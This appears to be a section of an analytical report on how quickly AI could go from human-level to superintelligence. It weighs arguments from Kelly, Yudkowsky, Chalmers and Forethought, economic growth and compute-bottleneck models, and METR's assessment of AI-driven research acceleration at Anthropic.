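Kelly mainly objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale. He argues that intelligence consists of many abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. A squirrel remembers where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody ranks squirrels above people. He also expects trade-offs, so that no machine could be the best at everything, just as no vehicle is. Finally, he asks how anyone knows that human intelligence isn't already close to the maximum.

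The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, yet all major-league centre fielders are far better at it than he is because they beat him at each skill. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way. This answers the claim about meaning, and the definition of superintelligence used here already requires superiority in virtually all domains rather than a score on one scale.

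How close people are to the best possible performance depends on the task. Chess programs have gained over 600 rating points since passing the best human players, so people were clearly not near the limit in that game. People were close to it in draughts. A program drew six games with the world champion in 1994, and in 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, so no machine can beat a player who makes no mistakes. Nobody knows whether AI research is more like chess or draughts in this respect.

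Kelly was closer to right about the unevenness of AI's abilities. AI now solves nearly all of FrontierMath, whose problems are hard even for specialists. In a 2025 contest on problems from the benchmark, 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and specialists together solved 35%, according to figures collected by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab. They had only four and a half hours, so the comparison overstates AI's advantage. Yet AI still fails at most of the freelance jobs that Christiano cited. An ordinary freelancer who can't do the mathematics can do most of those jobs.

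The same lab tried to measure this unevenness in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which gives each model and each group of people separate scores for different kinds of skill. At the end of August 2026, the best models outscored every human group on scientific knowledge, though the lab thinks this reflects recall more than the ability to do science. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below specialists. On long practical tasks, they were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist, and would pass a committee of specialists by mid-2027 if the current trend continued.

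That last crossing would take about a year, which is the kind of speed Yudkowsky's line suggests. But the estimate is weak because the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test and test-taker, and the human groups came out at different levels in four of its ten runs.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any overall score of intelligence depends on how much weight each ability gets, and that there is no correct set of weights. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman strengths with surprising failures "without passing through a phase of being overall humanlike". If they are right, there will be no particular day on which AI reaches human level, so the time from that point to superintelligence can't be measured.

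The time between human-level AI and superintelligence depends on which skills AI must master to count as human-level. Suppose that AI overtakes people in its first skill, mathematics, in 2025 and in its last in 2033, and becomes superintelligent in 2034. The gap is nine years if counted from the first skill and one year if counted from the last. The one-year gap doesn't require a sudden acceleration, because by the time AI catches up in its weakest skill, it has had years to pull ahead in the others and is already most of the way to superintelligence.

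Defining the start by AI research alone, as the AI Futures Project does with its Superhuman AI Researcher milestone, avoids this problem. A company can tell whether AI has reached the milestone by judging whether AI systems or the best human researchers would make more progress, without deciding how much weight to give chess, poetry or negotiation.

Research takes many skills, though, and AI is uneven there too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists reliability over long projects, truly new problems, knowing how much one knows, and learning from few examples among the areas where people still have a decisive advantage. A researcher who runs a project needs all of these. AI that is already superb at proofs and code may need them too before it can replace a laboratory's staff, and by then it will do much of the work far better than the people it replaces.

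An AI could do all of a company's research and still fail at running a vending machine. How long it then takes to become superintelligent depends on how quickly it can find and fix its remaining weaknesses.

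## AI that does AI research and the argument from feedback

AI that can do AI research can find and fix its own weaknesses, and each fix could make the next one easier to find. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and testing ideas takes computer chips as well as thinking. The feedback has to be strong enough to overcome both obstacles.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

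As a teenager in 1996, Yudkowsky put the argument in its simplest form in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years and asks "what happens when computer-based AIs are doing the research?" In the lines that Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, speed instead doubles every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

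Suppose AI systems that do research as well as people take two years to double computing speed. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Leitl (1996) disputed the premise at once in a mailing-list reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, denying that computer power was still doubling every two years. Leitl expected progress to come in jumps, the next one when massively parallel machines became common. This was too pessimistic, since chips went on improving quickly for years, but today's AI does run on massively parallel chips.

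A bigger problem with the series is that it assumes every doubling takes the same amount of work. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings had stayed on schedule because companies kept hiring more researchers. A fixed team of AI researchers would have needed to think 18 times faster just to keep the old pace.

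### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers made a more careful argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for AI more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+. Each premise has an exception for "defeaters", such as a war or a decision not to build the systems.

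Chalmers supported the step to AI+ by arguing that people will probably create AI with a method they can keep improving. For the step to AI++, he reasoned that AI+ will be better than people at designing AI, so it can build something better than itself, which can then do the same. This argument works if more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligence.

If each generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no successor is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so AI's ability to improve itself isn't enough to get to AI++. The argument also leaves open how long a generation takes. Fifty generations of six months each would take 25 years.

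### An equation for the loop

Economists who study innovation have an equation that covers both the difficulty of finding ideas and the time it takes:

dA/dt = c·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is software capability, roughly how much useful work a company's AI can do on a given number of chips. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is lower if they duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If β is 0, they get no harder, and the same research effort always brings the same percentage growth.

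While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI does it on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as capable does twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

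The table uses λ = 1 and an assumed two years for the first doubling. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as capable.

| β | r | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.4 days | 4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 7 months | 11.6 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 9.5 years | 49 years |

The top row is Yudkowsky's series, with the unstated assumption that β is 0. The row below is also an intelligence explosion, since each doubling is about 13% quicker than the last, but it takes almost twelve years to get as far. Showing that r is above 1 therefore establishes that the loop accelerates, but not that the gap will be short.

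The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it takes three months instead of two years, every total in the table is divided by eight, and ten doublings with an r of 0.8 take about six years. A loop that starts fast and slows down can therefore reach superintelligence sooner than one that starts slowly and speeds up.

### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organization in Oxford, has done the most detailed work on these numbers. In its March 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from data on past software progress that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025) then simulated how fast progress would become, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

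Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour, while the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden estimated r by adjusting one measurement five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Starting point: how often training efficiency in image recognition doubled for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
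| More efficient training also lets a company build more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger machines, each with its own easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The starting point comes from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and most of the adjustments are rough judgements. Small changes to these adjustments can move r from one side of 1 to the other. For example, using a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 for more capable models gives an r of about 0.9. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

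Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate how much faster software would improve as soon as AI systems started doing the research. Surveys of human AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested factors between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32, with a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

Their least certain estimate is how far software can improve before it hits a limit. They assumed that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in thirty years of learning. They then guessed how much better than the brain a system could learn, given that people learn from little data and spend much of their time on other things. In total, they allowed for further progress equal to 6 to 16 years at the recent pace.

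| AI progress, at the recent pace | Chance of it within one year | Chance of it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

In these figures, a year of AI progress means a year at the recent rate, from software and chips combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of AI progress from software alone would require six years of software progress at the recent rate.

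Most of the speed in a typical run comes from the sudden increase in research labour. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has lately doubled every three months, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies. With every parameter set to their median estimate, the first doubling after the AI researchers take over lasts eleven days, and the next is only about 3% shorter. After eight doublings, less than three months in, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 32 times if it had kept doubling every eleven days. The feedback makes a dramatic difference only in runs where r starts high and the limits are far away.

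Davidson and Houlden also estimate, very roughly, that an AI researcher far better than any human is about six years of progress beyond their starting point, and superintelligence in every field perhaps another four. That makes D ten years in the formula from the section on the length of the gap, and they put the chance of covering that distance in a year or less through better software alone at about 20%. A company would get there sooner if it kept buying chips, and later if it paused for safety tests or legal checks, which the simulation leaves out.

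*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, adds two feedback loops that involve hardware. AI could design better chips, and AI and robots could build more chip factories. Both would help once software reached its limits, but they would start more slowly because companies would have to manufacture the new chips and build the factories.

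### Whether chips would hold the AI researchers back

A company with 900 times as much labour and no more chips might soon have far more ideas than it could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with another standard formula from economics:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K the number of chips, L the amount of research labour and α the weight given to chips. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily labour and chips can replace each other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise the pace above a certain limit. The table gives that limit as a multiple of today's pace, with labour and chips weighted equally.

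| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Top speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold, and diminishing returns would then slow it down. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes an elasticity of 1, which removes this limit.

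Forethought replies that the manufacturing figures come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour thousands of times. The workers in those cases also didn't become smarter or think faster. Its best argument is that the scarce input is experiments rather than chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so better software eases the shortage of experiments.

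A sceptic can answer that the important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grow along with the models. Forethought notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. This shows that the shortage wasn't decisive at the pace of human research. It is weaker evidence about research with 900 times as much labour, where a previously minor shortage could become the main constraint.

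Forethought thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of chips would make little difference until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. It gives a 10–40% chance that companies could make five years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in under a year without more hardware.

### What the companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years. If companies respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of computing by using over 1% more of it per employee, the elasticity is above 1, and computing and researchers are good substitutes.

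When Whitfill and Wu counted raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily make up for a shortage of chips. When they instead counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. In that case, an explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set one off.

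The data are too limited to show which of these versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and the staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

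In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose randomly assigning different computing budgets to research teams and comparing their progress. This would provide much better evidence than prices and staff numbers, but only the AI companies could do it at a realistic scale. According to an automatic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for chips cuts their estimate of r to about a third, which puts it below 1.

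In 2026, METR tested a different part of the loop: what a company gains by spending more on AI researchers. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the AI agents found their first improvements cheaply but made hardly any further progress after a few thousand dollars. More AI labour brought little further gain at that point, though better models might keep finding improvements for longer.

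People could also be the bottleneck, if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that a company could then do with unlimited AI:

Maximum research = L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, L is the human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, a company can do at most 100 times as much research as its people could alone, and if AI can do 99%, the maximum is 10,000 times as much. If no task can make up for another, so that σ is 0, the limits fall to 10 and 100 times. A company could therefore see modest benefits from AI for years and then a large jump when AI learned to do the last few tasks.

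### Science as a loop that never exploded

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the world already has plenty of experience with self-improving systems. Science is one example, because scientists build instruments and computers that help the next scientists. In his view, science still advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, and that a brilliant mind can't get far ahead of its civilization on its own because most human ability is stored in books, tools and institutions.

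Yudkowsky replied that science has never improved the scientists' brains. In the growth equation, R rose because governments and companies hired more people, so the feedback loop was never closed in the way AI might close it. This explains why scientific progress didn't accelerate explosively, but it only partly answers Chollet. If exponentially more effort has produced only steady progress, then β is very high, and closing the loop would speed up progress only briefly.

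Whether progress has been steady depends on how it is measured. CITP, a Princeton research centre, published a graph of computer chess ratings that rose in almost a straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the programs' odds improved exponentially. For AI research, the useful measure is how much an improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one, which neither ratings nor odds show.

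The philosopher David Thorstad used similar evidence in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that ideas become harder to find, that any process slows to the speed of its slowest essential part, that chips face physical limits, and that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He concluded that Chalmers and Bostrom had given far too little evidence for fast, long-lasting growth.

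Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. With a β of 0.8, ideas get harder to find, but AI researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings, and even with Davidson and Houlden's median values it does so for only eight. However, he was arguing against the claim that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. A feedback loop that stopped after ten years' worth of progress would fall well short of that but might still produce superintelligence.

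Hanson made a different objection in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many companies, so no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could be enough. Progress since then has taken thousands of people and enormous numbers of chips, which supports Hanson on the size of the effort, but general learning methods have done better than systems that people filled with knowledge by hand, which supports Yudkowsky. A need for many small innovations is also less of an obstacle once AI can do research, because thousands of copies of an AI are best suited to work that divides into many small parts.

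### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and eight colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress has already started to accelerate on its own. Their test is whether progress would keep speeding up if a company added no people or chips. For that to happen, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1.

One of these numbers is the return to research, their counterpart of r. They set it at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year. Another is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on that index. There is almost no direct evidence about this number. For the product to exceed 1, each point has to increase the company's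 research by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

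The threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, and an error in that rate could change whether the threshold is passed. The same paper lists an estimate of tenfold growth a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. A fourfold boost would then be enough to pass it. But if the engineers are really only twice as productive, the gain is about 4% per point, too little under either estimate.

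In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. In their model, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times faster over those 16 points, rather than 4 times. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how far engineers' reports of their own productivity reflect faster research.

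Both calculations describe companies where people still do much of the work. If AI takes over the rest, people will no longer be a bottleneck, and the loop could quickly become much stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising already. In a note for METR, two of them wrote that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". A weak loop today is evidence that the explosion hasn't started, but we can infer much less from it about how soon superintelligence would follow once AI can do all the research.

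The loop could also speed up AI research without speeding up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy. A computer can check within minutes or hours whether a change makes a program faster, so AI can practise this kind of work millions of times. It can't practise running a hospital or negotiating a treaty in the same way, because the results take months or years to come in. Superintelligence requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, so it could still take years of slower learning to reach, even after very rapid progress in algorithms.

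## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

For a long time, outsiders could judge the strength of this feedback only from public benchmark scores and what AI companies chose to publish. METR published better evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. After examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks, METR's staff concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

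### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any acceleration came from AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people did the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff, and records of how much researchers used AI. It also held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models.

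METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the models' results. It can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones, and nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate them.

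Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year, not that its newest model is 1.9 times as capable as the last one.

The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

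The index also consists mostly of tasks that a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. METR's overall judgement was therefore looser than the interval. It thought the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

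METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, if Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI. The 80% figure is METR's judgement, since no experiment has compared Anthropic's progress with and without AI. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

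People still lead the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, but that the pace could increase further (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

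METR looked for anything likely to stop progress within twelve months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and found no evidence of a serious obstacle. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What Anthropic removed

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

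Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, as METR itself says. Its researchers disagreed, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at the outset.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Anthropic had a possible motive to exaggerate, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but the only available comparison suggests that it understated the speedup in public.

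METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

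### Why twelve times the output isn't twelve times the pace

In informal polls in October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The company's progress had only doubled, which may seem odd if the staff were right.

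They may well have been wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, sixteen experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

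Even if researchers' output were measured perfectly, it would not give the pace of progress, because progress also depends on chips. Suppose a company gets half its progress from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. AI doubles every researcher's output, but the company has no more chips for experiments, so algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of research output, to about 1.4 times its previous rate. The other half of progress is unchanged, so overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast.

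For overall progress to double, this company's algorithms would have to improve three times as fast, which would take nine times as much research output. With twelve times as much output, overall progress would be about 2.2 times as fast. This example assumes that the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of research output, but it shows how a twelvefold gain for researchers could be only about a twofold gain for the company.

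The same problem arises one step earlier, between writing code and doing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Researchers also read, plan and interpret results, so their research output doesn't necessarily grow eightfold too. Under a standard economic formula that gives equal weight to code and everything else, eight times the code with nothing else changed makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

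Thomas Kwa of METR tried several such formulas, and all of them gave a gain above two (Kwa 2026). He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful if AI writes long programs that people barely read. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, gave a much lower estimate for research engineering, a narrower activity.

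| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | How much more productive Anthropic's staff feel with AI | Informal polls, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per day | Anthropic's records |
| More than 2 times | A researcher's output with coding agents | Kwa's calculation |
| About 1.6 times | Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | *My picture of the present in AI* |
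| 1.9 times | Growth rate of Anthropic's capability index | METR's analysis |

Only the last row measures the pace of progress, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. Putting the 12 or the 8 into a formula for the time between human-level AI and superintelligence would give an answer several times too short.

### The companies' own records

AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This share shows how quickly programmers changed their habits, but it is weak evidence of who had the ideas. If an engineer decides exactly what a program should do and Claude writes every line, all of the code counts as written by AI. The share also can't rise much further, so it will hardly change even if AI goes from writing programs to running whole projects.

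Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a more relevant measure, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the index partly depends on Claude's ratings of itself. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, because people are likely to hand over routine tasks first.

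OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. According to OpenAI's own records, a person still had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

OpenAI also published a month-by-month record of how often its AI succeeded at real research tasks of different lengths. The first version covered January to July 2026, and a November update used a new method and covered a longer period. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. These records describe work that researchers actually wanted done, so they are a useful check on METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how long a task AI can handle.

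### Why the time horizon no longer measures the strongest models

METR calculates an AI's time horizon by giving it a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding out how long skilled people take to do each one. It then estimates how the AI's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why METR had to combine several sets of tasks. No single set could measure both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and models that write complex programs. The original collection therefore ranged from 66 small steps that each take a person seconds up to research problems that take experts eight hours.

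When METR tested Claude Opus 4.5, it found a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder. The shorter figure is the relevant one for anyone who needs the work to be right four times out of five. A time horizon of five hours therefore doesn't mean that someone could safely leave the AI with five hours of work. It also doesn't measure how long the AI can work or how long it takes over a task.

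METR first found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January 2026 revision, describes how METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. After these changes, growth in recent years looked closer to tenfold a year than to the earlier estimate of threefold.

But METR can measure a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded so often that METR could only put its horizon at 16 hours or more, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. To measure longer horizons, METR would need tasks that take skilled people weeks. Several people would have to do each task to establish how long it takes, which would cost months of salary, and a month of research is hard to grade automatically.

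Forecasters have converted other scores into time horizons. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. Benjamin Todd applied this rule to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models. His estimate is an extrapolation from weaker models, since nobody has tested whether the rule holds at horizons that long.

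### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Naam compared these conversions with the companies' records of real work. He found that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for failures that weren't the model's fault, such as impossible requests and broken tools. The conversions from benchmark scores gave almost nine hours for OpenAI and about six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

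Much of this difference could come from whose working time is measured. METR's times are for people who are good at the kind of work but new to the particular problem, whereas an OpenAI researcher already knows the company's code. Naam cites an estimate that such an expert may be up to ten times as fast. A task rated at two and a half hours on METR's scale might then take an OpenAI researcher 15 minutes. Applying the full factor of ten would reduce the differences from 33-fold and 41-fold to about 3-fold and 4-fold.

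If AI's horizon on real work doubled every four months, as some recent estimates suggest for METR's tasks, it would make up a factor of 33 in under two years. Naam's finding about growth is therefore more important. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the horizon on real work was falling further behind the benchmark. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

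This is good evidence that AI was not close to running research projects alone, but weaker evidence against METR's finding that progress has doubled. A researcher who hands over twenty 16-minute tasks a day saves more than five hours of work, minus the time spent explaining the tasks and checking the results. AI can speed up research a great deal this way without finishing any long project by itself, and METR found that Anthropic's staff use it mostly as an assistant. The two findings also concern different companies. Naam used hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's.

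### Whether growing inputs explain the acceleration

According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much AI contributed. If they are right, the acceleration will last only as long as companies can keep increasing those inputs at the same rate.

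The companies had more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total revenue growth would have accelerated even if both companies had kept growing at those rates.

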